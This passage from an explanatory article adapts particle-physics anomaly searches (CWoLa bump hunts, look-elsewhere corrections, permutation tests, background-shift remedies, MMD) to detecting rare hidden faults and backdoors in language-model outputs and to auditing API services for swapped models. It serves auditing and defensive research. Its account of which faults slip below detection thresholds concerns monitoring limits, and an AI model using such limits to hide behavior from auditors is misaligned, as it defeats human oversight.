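For a more realistic test, the researchers simulated collisions that produce two jets. They divided the data into five parts and scored each part with networks trained on the other four. For each part they trained four groups of twenty networks, kept the best network from each group and averaged the four scores. This required 400 networks for each position of the window. Averaging reduces the effect of chance clusters because different networks tend to pick up different chance clusters but the same real signal. The window around the new particle's mass contained 522 signal collisions and 81,341 background collisions, an excess of 1.8 standard deviations. When the researchers kept only the 0.2% of collisions with the highest scores, the excess grew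 to 7 standard deviations.

### How many examples a known feature requires

In an easier version of the problem, the tester already knows which feature to count. Suppose each sample contains n examples, and signal makes up a fraction ε of the first sample and none of the second. The feature appears in a share q of signal examples and a share p of background examples. Its expected share is p + ε(q − p) in the first sample and p in the second, so the two differ by ε(q − p).

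If the signal adds only a little to the count, each share has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n. The difference between them has twice that variance, and its standard deviation is the square root of 2p(1 − p)/n. Setting the expected difference equal to z standard deviations and solving for n gives

n = 2 z² p(1 − p) / (ε² (q − p)²)

If a fault appears in one response in a thousand, and those responses always contain a phrase that also appears in 1% of harmless responses, then ε = 0.001, q = 1 and p = 0.01. With z = 5, the formula gives about 505,000 responses in each sample. The phrase would appear about 5,050 times in the clean sample and 5,550 times in the other, and chance alone moves the difference by about 100.

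Particle physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery, which corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million. A developer who tests a single phrase, chosen beforehand, at a false alarm rate of 5% needs 1.64 standard deviations, which takes about 55,000 responses per sample. In both cases the expected result lies exactly at the threshold, so the test would miss the fault half the time. Detecting the fault 90% of the time at five standard deviations takes about 800,000 responses per sample.

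If both samples contain signal, ε becomes the difference between their signal fractions. The engineers' phrase appears in half of faulty responses, and with signal fractions of 2% and 0.1%, the formula gives about 5,700 responses per sample. This is too low because the fault nearly doubles the number of times the phrase appears in the new pile, which increases the variance. Including the increase gives about 8,600, which agrees with the gap of about five standard deviations in the engineers' piles of 10,000.

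Collins and colleagues use a similar calculation to show when a feature improves a bump hunt. If the feature appears in a share q of the signal and a share p of the background, keeping only events with that feature multiplies the signal by q and the random variation of the background by √p. The significance therefore changes by a factor of q/√p, and the feature helps only if q is greater than √p. For example, a feature that appears in 1% of the background must appear in more than 10% of the signal. The same ratio measures how much a classifier helps, with q and p as the shares of signal and background above its cutoff. In AI testing, the developer decides how many responses to collect, so the total count provides no evidence of a change, unlike in a bump hunt. All the evidence has to come from features of the responses.

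### The general formula and its limit

The same reasoning works for any number of features. The chi-squared distance measures how far one distribution is from another:

χ²(p_S, p_B) = sum over x of (p_S(x) − p_B(x))² / p_B(x)

According to the mixture equation, a sample with signal fraction ε differs from pure background by p_M − p_B = ε(p_S − p_B). Substituting this into the definition gives

χ²(p_M, p_B) = ε² χ²(p_S, p_B)

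For a single feature that is either present or absent, χ²(p_S, p_B) is (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)), so the earlier formula becomes

n = 2 z² / (ε² χ²(p_S, p_B))

This also holds for many features if the tester scores each example by its likelihood ratio L and compares the two samples' average scores. For weak signals, the averages differ by εχ², and each average has a variance of about χ²/n. Setting the difference equal to z times its standard deviation gives the same n.

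Because the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε², a fault that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many. A more distinctive feature increases χ², which is 99 for the phrase above, and so reduces the number needed, but it doesn't change this scaling. If the reference model's sample is r times as large as the suspect model's, the 2 in the formula becomes 1 + 1/r, so even an unlimited reference sample only halves the number of responses needed from the suspect model.

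Raising the signal fraction is much more effective. In the realistic simulation by Collins and colleagues, signal made up 0.16% of all collisions but 0.64% of those in the window. A fourfold increase in the fraction reduces the required sample by a factor of 16. The physicists had to discard about 85% of their data to achieve this, but a developer who suspects, for example, that a fault mostly affects medical questions can simply generate more answers to them.

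The formula does not apply when the feature never appears in the background, because χ² is then infinite. Some backdoors might come close to this case, for example by making a model print a fixed string of nonsense. The chance that n examples contain no instance of the feature is about e^(−nεq), which falls to 5% when n = 3/(εq). For ε = 0.001 and q = 1, that is 3,000 examples, compared with 505,000 for the phrase that also appears in 1% of the background.

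One instance is enough only if the tester knows that the background cannot produce it. Usually the tester knows only that the reference sample contains none. If the two samples are the same size and there is no real difference between them, each instance is equally likely to appear in either one, so the chance that all k appear in the suspect sample is 1/2^k. Five instances are needed to bring this chance below 0.05, and finding five takes about 5,000 examples when the fault occurs once in a thousand.

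### Why a learned classifier needs more

The formula assumes that the tester knows the feature, or the likelihood ratio, before looking at the data. A classifier has to learn it from the same kind of noisy samples, and the tester must then measure the difference on examples held out from training.

A simple linear classifier shows how much this can cost. Suppose each response has d independent measurements and the signal changes the average of only one of them. The classifier compares the averages of the two training samples and gives each measurement a weight equal to the difference it finds. If the useful measurement would have a significance of z by itself, its weight is about z times as large as the typical random weight of each of the others. On fresh samples of the same size, the expected significance of the combined score is about

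z² / √(z² + d)

A difference that would reach 5 standard deviations with a known feature reaches about 4.2 when the classifier has 10 measurements to choose from. With an embedding of 1,000 numbers, it reaches only 0.8, because the random weights have more effect than the useful one. To reach 5 again, the tester would need about seven times as many training examples and an equal number of test examples.

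Irrelevant features can degrade a neural network's performance much more than the linear calculation predicts, since the network also fits combinations of features. Cheng, Singh and Nachman (2024) measured this in *Incorporating Physical Priors into Weakly-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, using simulated collisions described by six features of the jets. When they added ten features of pure noise, distributed identically in signal and background, an ordinary network trained on mixed samples needed a signal about ten times as strong to perform as well. The linear calculation gives an increase of less than 30%. A tester who couldn't raise the signal fraction would need about a hundred times as much data to compensate, according to the sample-size formula.

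Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which boosted decision trees handled irrelevant features better than neural networks did. This suggests that the engineers should start with a short list of measurements or a strongly simplified embedding, though the list might leave out whatever the fault changes. In *Full-event anomaly detection for new physics searches at the Electron-Ion Collider* (2026), a study of a planned collider, Athanasakos, Grieninger and colleagues compared a network that received nearly every particle in the collision with a decision-tree classifier that received 36 summary numbers. The network gave the higher significance at all three cutoffs tested. It had been pretrained on many jets, so it did not have to learn from scratch which patterns among particles matter. A pretrained text embedding might give AI developers a similar advantage, though many of its numbers would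 still be irrelevant to any particular fault.

### Where CWoLa stopped working

*Comparing Weak- and Unsupervised Methods for Resonant Anomaly Detection* (Collins, Martín-Ramiro and colleagues, 2021) compares CWoLa with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and then tries to reconstruct it. Examples it reconstructs badly count as anomalies, so an autoencoder is a kind of outlier detector. The researchers added between 175 and 730 signal collisions to about 537,000 background collisions and looked for a bump in a window around the signal's mass.

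CWoLa worked well when the signal was at least 0.3% of the background in the window, and its significance exceeded 5 standard deviations at ratios of about 0.4% and above. In one run at 0.4%, CWoLa raised the significance to 7.6 standard deviations, while the autoencoder reached 4.1. In a run at 0.24%, CWoLa reached 2.6 and the autoencoder 3.1. The autoencoder does not learn from the signal, so how well it recognizes signal collisions hardly depends on how many there are.

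That advantage applied to only one of the two signals they tested, in which the new particle decayed into two lighter particles, each with a mass of 500 GeV (a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV). When the lighter particles had a mass of 300 GeV, the autoencoder could not find the rare signal either, because it reconstructed some heavy background jets less accurately than the signal jets. Below 0.3%, an outlier detector is worth trying, but it may flag unusual background jets instead of the signal.

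*The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) reports a broader test, a public challenge in which research teams had to determine whether each of three "black boxes" of about a million simulated collisions contained a new particle. The first box contained 834 signal collisions. Four of the nine teams that submitted answers before the organizers revealed the contents got the particle's mass approximately right. CWoLa was not among the nine entries. Collins and Nachman ran it afterward, without using their knowledge of the signal to adjust it, and found an excess of 5 standard deviations at a mass of 3.5 TeV, below the true mass of 3.8 TeV.

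In their original study, they had discarded all collisions with very heavy jets to keep the classifier from inferring the total mass. In the Olympics, they instead divided each jet's mass by the total mass. The original rule would have removed the signal from the first box. AI developers face a similar risk when they delete features to make two samples more alike, because those features may contain the hidden behavior.

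The second box contained no signal, but four teams reported a particle anyway. CWoLa, again applied afterward, found no significant excess. No method found the signal in the third box, although it contained 3,200 signal collisions, nearly four times as many as the first box had. The particle decayed in two different ways, and the organizers had chosen the numbers so that finding only one of them would not give a significant result. One decay also produced ordinary-looking gluon jets, which made the jet shapes less useful. Attempts to adapt CWoLa to this box badly distorted the background. The success of a search therefore depends on the form of the signal as well as its fraction. A fault that takes several forms, each resembling normal behavior, would be harder to find than a rarer fault with one distinctive form.

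One team in the challenge used Tag N' Train, a variant that creates its own mixed samples. An autoencoder uses one jet in each collision to sort the collisions into a group with more signal and a group with less. A classifier then learns to tell the groups apart using the other jet. This worked when signal made up 9% or 1% of the data. At 0.3% and 0.1%, there was too little signal to learn from, and Tag N' Train did worse than the autoencoder alone. With a mass window added, it did about as well as the standard CWoLa bump hunt at 0.3%. At 0.1%, the version with the mass window did not improve on the autoencoder, and the standard CWoLa search did worse.

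In their Electron-Ion Collider study, Athanasakos and colleagues found a similar range with different physics and a much larger network. They trained on 115,000 collisions from each sample. The AUC for signal against background stayed close to 0.5 for signal fractions below 0.1%, then climbed to about 0.9 at 0.4%. At 1%, the classifier raised the expected significance from 0.97 to 10.44 standard deviations, while an autoencoder only roughly doubled it.

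Those results are for a perfect reference sample. When the researchers replaced it with collisions from a generative model trained on the sidebands, the classifier still enriched the signal, but by less. They warn that, with more data, a classifier can become sensitive to smaller errors in the background. The sample-size formula therefore gives a minimum, and collecting the half million responses is useful only if the two backgrounds match closely enough.

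### What these fractions mean for other sample sizes

Significance in the formula depends on ε√n, so the smallest detectable fraction falls as the samples grow, and 0.3% is not a universal limit. The threshold was near 1/√n in both the autoencoder comparison and the Electron-Ion Collider study. The window in the autoencoder comparison contained roughly 90,000 background collisions, so a signal of 0.3% was about 270 collisions, close to the 300 by which the background count typically varies. In the Electron-Ion Collider study, the classifier began to work between 115 and 460 signal collisions, and the typical variation was about 340.

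By this rough rule, a signal would have to make up about 1% of a sample of 10,000 responses to be detected, and detecting a signal fraction of 0.1% would take about a million responses. The engineers' fault, with a difference of 1.9 percentage points, would be detectable, but only if the responses were as informative as these jets and the two backgrounds were nearly identical.

A study of gamma-ray sources shows how much the rule depends on the signal. The Fermi space telescope's catalog lists about 2,400 unidentified sources. *Weakly supervised machine learning for model-agnostic searches of new phenomena* (Krämer, Manconi and Nippel, 2026) tested whether a classifier could find unusual sources by comparing a sample of known types with a mixed sample, using boosted decision trees trained on the brightness of each source at different energies.

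The method worked best for pulsars hidden among active galaxies, whose spectra differ clearly from those of pulsars. The share of pulsars it found rose with the signal fraction and approached the 82% found by a classifier trained on true labels. Simulated clumps of dark matter were harder to find because their spectra resemble those of ordinary sources. With equal-sized samples, the method found more of these clumps as the signal fraction rose, but it also wrongly flagged many more ordinary sources.

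The hardest test involved small wiggles that hypothetical particles called axions could produce in the spectra of pulsars. The mixed sample contained 1,200 spectra, 10% of them with wiggles. When the wiggles were strong, the classifier found 49% of them and wrongly flagged 7.5% of normal spectra. When they were weak, it found only 12.5% and wrongly flagged 7.8%, so a flagged spectrum was only slightly more likely than any other to have wiggles. Even a classifier trained on true labels found only 16% of the weak wiggles. The sample's 120 altered spectra were well above the rough rule's threshold of about 35, but the weak wiggles were too faint compared with the noise.

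Krämer and colleagues also matched the backgrounds by drawing both from the same collection of sources. They present the method as a way to choose candidates for further study. They leave applying it to the real unidentified sources for later, because selection effects could also make those sources differ from the known ones.

### Using prior knowledge

Cheng and colleagues developed Prior-Assisted Weak Supervision (PAWS), which gives up some generality to find rarer signals. Physicists first describe a family of possible signals. In the family used in this study, a heavy particle decays into two lighter ones. The three unknowns are the masses of the lighter particles and how often one of them decays into three quarks instead of two. The team simulated signals with many different masses and trained a classifier on labeled examples, with the masses as additional inputs. For any member of the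 family, this classifier estimates the likelihood ratio L.

They then froze the classifier and compared the unlabeled data with a background sample. Training in this step could adjust only the three unknown quantities and the signal fraction. An ordinary network of the same size has tens of thousands of adjustable weights, so it has far more ways to fit chance patterns.

PAWS found signals more than ten times weaker than ordinary training on mixed samples could find. The ten noise features had no effect on it, because the classifier had already learned which features matter. It matched a classifier trained with labels on the exact signal, down to a signal of about 0.1% of the background. Cheng and colleagues conclude that no method could be useful below 0.03% in their data. At that level the signal starts at 0.13 standard deviations, and even the fully supervised classifier, which multiplies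 the significance by about 20, cannot raise it to a convincing level. A larger dataset would lower this limit.

The method did not extend well to masses outside the range of the simulated signals. It also depends on simulations, which CWoLa was designed to avoid. AI developers could do something similar by fine-tuning models to show many variants of a suspected fault, such as recommendations for different products in different styles. They would then train a classifier on the models' responses. This might make the search for a hidden advertisement much more sensitive, but it would probably not help them find the goblins.

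### Searches in real collider data

In 2020, the ATLAS Collaboration published the first CWoLa bump hunt on real data. It looked for a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces a jet, and gave the classifier only the masses of the two jets. It found no significant excess.

CMS later searched for the same general type of decay with several anomaly detection methods, including Tag N' Train and others that train on mixed samples, and also found no significant excess. The CMS Collaboration's *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025) compares the methods. Their scores were often only weakly correlated, so one method may detect a signal that another misses.

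CMS also tested its approach on a known particle, the top quark. The researchers trained classifiers to pick out top-quark jets in real data without a model of what such jets look like. They tried three windows of jet mass, and the top quarks showed up clearly in two of them. In one of these windows, the classifier improved the selection only moderately at first. When the researchers restricted the data to collisions with signs of a bottom quark, which top quarks usually produce, the share of top quarks rose and the classifier performed nearly as well as one trained with labels. They measured this performance in simulation but trained the classifier on real collisions, so the result is good evidence that raising the signal fraction helps outside artificial datasets.

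A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. A classifier trained on data without a signal has nothing useful to learn, so physicists cannot use it to check how well the search would have detected a hypothetical particle. They have to add simulated signal collisions to the data, train new classifiers and see whether the search finds the signal, then repeat this for different particles and signal fractions. According to Kasieczka and colleagues, ATLAS trained tens of thousands of networks to calculate the limits for its first search. To report that a new model has no hidden fault above a certain rate, a developer would similarly need to plant known faults in the responses at different rates and rerun the whole test each time.

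## Collider data without a signal: how false alarms arise

Four teams in the LHC Olympics reported a new particle in a set of collisions that contained none. A comparison of two AI models can produce the same kind of false alarm for two reasons. Any two finite samples differ somewhere by chance, and a flexible classifier is good at finding where. The backgrounds may also really differ in ways unrelated to the signal. Careful data handling controls false alarms from chance but not those from a background shift.

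### Looking in many places

The look-elsewhere effect grows quickly with the number of tests. If nothing has changed and an engineer tests 25 unrelated phrases, each at a false alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72%. Physicists use the term local p-value for the p-value of the most striking result taken by itself. The global p-value is the probability that chance would produce a result at least as striking anywhere in the search. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local p-value.

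Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, simulate datasets of 100,000 events with no signal and search them for a narrow peak at any position. In one dataset the largest excess is 2.1 standard deviations, a local p-value of about 0.02. About 65% of such datasets have an excess at least that large somewhere by chance. A local p-value of 0.0008 corresponds to a global p-value of about 0.04, a trial factor of about 50.

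The trial factor depends on what counts as "elsewhere". The engineers could count every phrase in one comparison, every comparison they run on the new model, or every test their company runs in a year. By convention, physicists correct only for the search they are publishing and rely on the strict five-standard-deviation threshold to cover the rest. A developer who uses a p-value threshold of 0.05 has no such margin. Grosso and colleagues consider a global p-value incomplete unless the analyst states which definition of "elsewhere" they used.

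With a trained classifier, there are no separate places to count, because a single training run can fit fluctuations of any shape, anywhere in the data. A search for a peak checks one position at a time and can produce a false alarm only from a fluctuation shaped like a peak.

### Testing on the training data, on a held-out half, or in rotation

Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025), in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, measured how much this matters for CWoLa. They used samples that contained only background, so every significant result was a false alarm. In the simplest experiment, each event had two features drawn from bell curves. The researchers divided the plane into 25 squares, found the square where a sample of 25,000 events most exceeded expectations, and calculated a p-value for that square. They then replaced the squares with a neural network or boosted decision trees, trained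 to tell the 25,000 events from a second sample with the same distribution. They repeated the tests on simulated jet collisions, with four features per collision and 120,000 collisions per sample.

They compared three ways of dividing the data. The third, which Collins and colleagues also used, is five-fold rotation, or k-folding with k = 5. Classifiers trained on four fifths of the data score the remaining fifth, and the researchers add up the counts from all five rounds. ATLAS and CMS use this scheme in their searches too.

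| Use of the data | p-values without a signal | Quality of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test on everything | Far too small | Best |
| Train on one half, test on the other | Correct | Worst |
| Five-fold rotation | Slightly too small in most cases | In between |

When a classifier is tested on its own training data, the chance clusters it learned count as evidence of a signal. The errors were worse for the collisions than for the bell curves, probably because a classifier can find more chance patterns in four features than in two. For the decision trees and one version of the network, some p-values were exactly zero, so no correction could be fitted.

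Testing on a held-out half solves this problem for every type of classifier, because a chance cluster in one half is no more likely than any other to appear in the other half. But it reduces sensitivity, because halving the test data lowers the significance of a given difference by a factor of about 1.4, and a classifier trained on half the data is worse at recognizing the signal.

Rotation gives p-values that are too small, even though no classifier ever scores an event that it trained on, because the rounds are not independent. Suppose there are only two parts, A and B, and a chance cluster falls partly in each. In the first round, the researchers choose that region because of the excess in A, and they find an excess there in B. In the second round, they choose the same region because of the excess in B, and they find the excess in A. Each round is a valid test by itself, but the two tend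 to succeed together, so the combined count varies more than it would if they were independent, and very small p-values occur too often. With more than two parts, the training sets also overlap. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, the error grew as the number of parts increased from two to five and ten.

Stopping the training early, before a network starts to fit noise, made the five-fold p-values correct in the bell-curve experiment. It did not correct them for decision trees, which assign each group of similar events a score based on the training data and so retain some of its noise. The networks that used early stopping were also the worst at finding a real signal. A network often began to detect the signal only after about 40 passes through the data, but the stopping rule usually restored a version from the first ten. Hein and colleagues conclude that rotation is a good compromise if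 researchers measure the remaining error and correct for it. They also warn that seemingly small changes to the setup can alter the error considerably, so the check should resemble the final analysis as closely as possible.

### What a permutation test guarantees

Hein and colleagues could measure these errors because they had plenty of events without a signal. The engineers with two sets of responses have no such data, but they can shuffle the labels "old" and "new".

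The guarantee is strong. Let T be any number that the engineers calculate from the responses and their labels. If the labels are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that every assignment of labels to responses is equally probable, then the permutation p-value satisfies

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α

for every threshold α and every sample size. The proof takes one step. Under the null hypothesis, the real labeling is just one of many equally probable labelings, so its value of T is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. It falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. As *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) emphasizes, this holds for any T, however complicated, but it says nothing about power. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that a random selection of shuffles is enough, provided that the real labeling counts as one of them. This is why the formula for the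 p-value adds 1 to both counts.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the other condition, that the tester must fix T before seeing the data. Suppose the engineers try five embeddings, keep the one that best separates the old responses from the new, and use only that one in the shuffles. The p-value is then too small, because they chose the embedding to separate the real labels but did not repeat that choice for the shuffled ones. They can avoid this by choosing the embedding on separate data or by choosing again among all five within every shuffle.

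The same reasoning applies to training. If the engineers train a classifier once on all 20,000 responses and then shuffle the labels without retraining, the result is invalid because the classifier has memorized details of the real labeling. They can instead train on one half and shuffle only the labels of the other, which requires a single training run. Or they can use all the data and retrain from scratch for every shuffle. T then includes the whole procedure, so the classifier can fit chance patterns in the shuffled data just as it can in the real data. Retraining for every shuffle also makes five-fold rotation exact, since the dependence between rounds is present in the shuffles too.

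Retraining takes a lot of computing time. Five-fold rotation with 999 shuffles requires 5,000 training runs, which is feasible for decision trees on a few dozen features but not for a large network. According to Grosso and colleagues, establishing a significance of five standard deviations would take about ten million repetitions. They still regard full recalibration as the gold standard, because it gives correct p-values while using all the data for both training and testing. Nobody has yet established how much sensitivity rotation loses in comparison.

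Using only balanced shuffles, in which each new pile contains equal numbers of old and new responses, breaks the guarantee. Balanced shuffles dilute a real difference most thoroughly, but the real labeling is completely unbalanced, so it does not belong to the group the engineers are comparing it with. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) warns that this restriction can raise the false alarm rate above the threshold, by at most a factor of about two according to its analysis.

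### Why no test detects everything

A valid test can still miss a large change. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) describes the well-known limitation that any test of whether data fit a given distribution has poor power against small departures, except in a finite number of directions.

As an artificial example, suppose a model ends each answer with one of a million equally likely sentences. Retraining makes a random half of them 10% more likely and the other half 10% less likely. With 10,000 responses from each version, someone who knew which half had become more common could detect the change at about seven standard deviations. Without that knowledge, they would see almost every sentence at most once in each version's responses, and would have almost no evidence of a change. To detect this change, a test has to assume something about which sentences belong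 together, and that assumption makes it less sensitive to other changes.

The choice of features and classifier therefore determines which faults the engineers can find. A test on embeddings of whole responses might detect a change of topic and miss a change in punctuation. Amram and colleagues recommend running several tests with different assumptions. This creates another look-elsewhere effect, but the correction for it can be small. For example, MMDAgg, a method that Grosso and colleagues describe, runs the same kind of test at several scales, from fine differences to broad ones, and calibrates them jointly with a common set of shuffles. Tests at similar scales tend to give similar results, so the correction is smaller than it would be for unrelated tests.

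### How a background shift creates an artificial bump

Shuffling does not protect against background shift. If the backgrounds differ, the two samples come from different distributions, so a small p-value is correct.

In a bump hunt, such a difference can look like a discovery. If ordinary jets become wider as the total mass of a collision increases, the classifier learns which widths are typical of the mass window. The collisions with the highest scores then come mostly from the window. When physicists keep only those, they estimate the background from the few sideband collisions that remain. The estimate is too low, so the ordinary collisions in the window appear as a peak.

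A classifier that has learned only noise can still distort the background. *Resonant anomaly detection without background sculpting* (Hallin, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2022) tested this with artificial background events spread evenly over masses from −10 to 10. Each event had two features with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of c times the mass. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish two identical background samples in a narrow window around zero, then applied them to the whole range and kept the events that scored above a strict cutoff. The selected events were still spread evenly with c = 0.001, but severely distorted with c = 0.1. At c = 0.1 and a mass of 10, each feature's average is a full standard deviation away from its average in the training window, so the classifier is extrapolating when it scores those events.

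In more realistic data, a shift too small to notice on a plot can produce a very large false excess. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, trained decision trees on the LHC Olympics development data to tell the window from the sidebands. They gave each collision in the window a conformal p-value, which is essentially the share of sideband collisions that score at least as high. If the backgrounds matched, about 5% of background collisions in the window would have a p-value below 0.05. Instead, 8.7% did, although the average background score was only slightly higher in the window (0.292) than in the sidebands (0.283). Across 62,000 collisions, this produced an apparent excess of 46 standard deviations, while the real signal in the window amounted to only about 3.

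Using more sideband collisions did not help, as the 8.7% figure stayed the same whether Araz and Spannowsky used 100 or 380,000. More data from the window would make the problem worse, because the significance of a constant bias grows with the square root of the sample size.

A small shift between two samples can outweigh a rare signal in training. When the samples differ only slightly, the amount a classifier can reduce its training loss is roughly proportional to the chi-squared distance between them. The fault in the earlier sample-size calculation, which occurs in one response in a thousand, adds ε² χ² = 0.001² × 99, or about 0.0001, to this distance. A rise in the share of answers with headings from 20% to 20.4% adds 0.004² / (0.2 × 0.8), which is also 0.0001. A rise to 21% adds about six times as much. Few developers would notice a change of one percentage point, but a classifier could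 reduce its loss more by learning it than by learning the fault.

Background shift can hide a real signal as well as create a false one. In *Simulation-Assisted Decorrelation for Resonant Anomaly Detection*, Benkendorfer, Le Pottier and Nachman (2020) deliberately made jet mass depend on total mass by adding a tenth of the total mass to each jet's mass. They also added 1,500 signal collisions, but ordinary CWoLa could not identify the signal. At strict cutoffs it did worse than random selection, because the signal looked more like the sidebands than like the window.

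### Matching the backgrounds

The simplest remedy is to use only features that are unrelated to whatever separates the samples, as Collins and colleagues did in the original search. CMS also weighted the collisions in two of its methods so that jet momentum had the same distribution in both samples. The engineers could weight the old responses to match the new ones in length. But forcing the classifier's scores to be unrelated to the version label could remove a real signal because, as Benkendorfer and colleagues point out, a signal is itself a relationship between the features and the region where it occurs.

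A second approach estimates the background in the window. CATHODE uses the sidebands to train a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping at each mass between complicated data and a simple bell curve. It interpolates the mapping into the window and generates artificial background collisions there. A classifier then learns to tell the real window collisions from the artificial ones. This method makes the training more robust, but applying the classifier outside the window can still distort the mass distribution. Hallin and colleagues introduced LaCATHODE to fix this problem. It trains the classifier on the bell-curve version of the data, where the background looks the same at every mass if the mapping is accurate. In their tests, LaCATHODE kept much of CATHODE's sensitivity and avoided the artificial bumps.

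Interpolation requires an ordered variable, such as time. If a fault affects a service for one week, developers could model how responses drift from day to day in the surrounding weeks. Interpolation does not apply to the engineers' comparison because there are no intermediate points between two versions of a model.

Even inaccurate simulations can help. SALAD trains one classifier in the sidebands to learn how real collisions differ from simulated ones, and uses the result to correct the simulation in the window. A second classifier then compares the real window collisions with the corrected simulation. Benkendorfer and colleagues proposed a simpler change to CWoLa, adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the classifier could tell the window from the sidebands in simulated background, which contains no signal. On the data where ordinary CWoLa had failed, this method performed nearly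 as well as a classifier with perfectly matched backgrounds, and SALAD performed similarly. In an AI comparison, a pair of models known to differ only in harmless ways might take the place of the simulation.

Araz and Spannowsky tried to correct the p-values without retraining their classifier. They weighted each sideband collision by how much more common its score was in the window than in the sidebands. The share of background collisions with p-values below 0.05 returned to 5.0%, and the excess fell from 46 standard deviations to 0.2. But the real signal disappeared as well. Estimating the weights from the window carries this risk because perfect weights would make the sidebands match everything in the window, including the signal. When they raised the signal from 0.6% to 1.05% of the background, their method found an excess of 4.6 standard deviations after correcting for the five windows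 searched. The weights evidently removed only part of that signal, but the method is poorly suited to very rare signals.

### Allowing for known differences

The New Physics Learning Machine takes another approach. It accepts that the reference sample is imperfect and includes the known imperfections in the test. D'Agnolo, Grosso and colleagues (2021), in *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine*, assign each one a nuisance parameter, ν, which might represent an error in the calibration of the detector. Separate measurements limit how large ν can plausibly be. The researchers simulate the background at several values of ν and train networks to learn how it changes:

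n(x | ν) ≈ n(x | 0) exp(ν δ1(x) + ½ ν² δ2(x))

Here n(x | ν) is the expected number of background events with features x, and δ1 and δ2 are the functions that the networks learn. A further network, f, represents any other departure from the background by multiplying n(x | ν) by exp(f(x)). The test statistic is

t = 2 log [ max over f and ν of L(f, ν) / max over ν of L(0, ν) ]

where L is the probability of the data, including the separate measurements, under the given f and ν. The statistic measures how much better the data fit when f can vary than when only the nuisances can. If a calibration error explains the whole discrepancy, both fits improve by about the same amount and t stays small.

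D'Agnolo and colleagues checked this with artificial data generated at values of ν different from the reference sample's. The improvement from the full fit was typically large enough to look like a discovery by itself. After they subtracted the improvement due to the nuisances, the results followed the distribution expected without a signal, whatever the value of ν. This worked only if the network was simple enough for the amount of data, and that simplicity limits the kinds of signal it can represent.

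In May 2026, Amram and colleagues described this as the only signal-agnostic two-sample method that accounts for such uncertainties. They consider it best suited to a fairly small number of features. For language models, the nuisances might include the length of answers, the use of headings and the randomness setting used in sampling. The engineers could instruct the old version to write longer answers, or change its settings, to learn how its responses change. The method would then discount differences of that kind. It would not discount a harmless change that nobody had included, and it would miss a fault that looked like one of the nuisances. If the fault were padding answers with useless text, for example, the method might treat it as an ordinary difference in length.

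Any remedy needs a check on data without a signal. ATLAS trained a generative model on a random fraction of its real data, too small for the model to learn a rare signal, and used it to produce many artificial datasets. Running the full search on these datasets revealed a significant bias at low masses that other checks had not fully shown. The engineers could easily compare two sets of the old version's responses to the same prompts, which would expose programming errors and incorrect p-values. But both sets would have the same background, so the comparison could not show whether a remedy for background shift had worked.

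### From a difference to a fault

Two versions of a language model almost always differ in some harmless way, so the null hypothesis that their responses have identical distributions is usually false. With enough responses, a sensitive and valid test will reject it. The low p-value then shows only that the versions differ, which the engineers probably already knew, and not whether the difference is a fault.

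To find out what a classifier has detected, Amram and colleagues suggest comparing the features of the highest-scoring examples with those of typical ones. Another method replaces one feature at a time with values from other examples and measures how much the scores change. If the scores depend mostly on headings, the classifier has probably learned a change in style. These checks may miss a signal in a combination of features, and the engineers would still have to read the highest-scoring responses.

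Reading these responses may suggest a specific fault, such as unprompted product recommendations. Testing for it on the same responses would not give a meaningful p-value, because the engineers chose the test based on what they read. Amram and colleagues recommend setting aside 20% to 50% of the data at the start for this purpose. With 10,000 responses from each version, this leaves 2,000 to 5,000 per version that neither the classifier nor the engineers have examined. The engineers can write down a definition of the fault, have someone apply it to those responses without knowing which version wrote them, and compare the two counts. A small p-value is then evidence that product recommendations in particular have become more common.

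## Llama models behind 31 services: detecting that a model changed

An auditor who suspects that a service has swapped its model has an easier task than engineers who compare two versions of a model. If the service runs the advertised model, its responses have exactly the expected distribution, so the null hypothesis can be true and any difference is worth knowing about. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Customers send prompts through an API (a programming interface) and see only the responses. To save money, a company might run a quantized version, which stores the weights with fewer bits, or a different model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports the first large audit of such services with a two-sample test. One of its side experiments shows why comparing two versions of a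 model is difficult.

### The maximum mean discrepancy

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of possible 50-token responses is astronomically large. A few hundred responses may include no two that are identical, so counting exact matches reveals little. Gao and colleagues measured partial similarity instead. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that depends on a kernel, a function k(a, b) that scores how similar two responses are. If a and a′ are independent responses from one model to a prompt, and b and b′ are independent responses from another, then

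MMD = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

If the two models are the same, their responses resemble each other as much as responses from a single model do, so the MMD is zero. The test averages the MMD over all the prompts.

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. Suppose one model begins 60% of its answers to a prompt with "The" and 40% with "In", while the other uses each word half the time. Two answers from the first model start alike with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. For two answers from the second model the probability is 0.50, and for one from each it is also 0.50. The first position therefore contributes 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02 to the MMD. Squaring the change in each word's share and adding the results gives the same number, 0.1² + 0.1². In general,

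MMD = sum over positions i and tokens t of (p_i(t) − q_i(t))²

where p_i(t) and q_i(t) are the shares of the two models' responses that have token t at position i.

The test needs few samples because small shifts at many positions add up. But it depends only on how common each token is at each position. Two models that used the same tokens equally often at each position, but combined them differently, would have an MMD of zero. An extra token at the start also moves every later token by one position, so two nearly identical responses can look unrelated.

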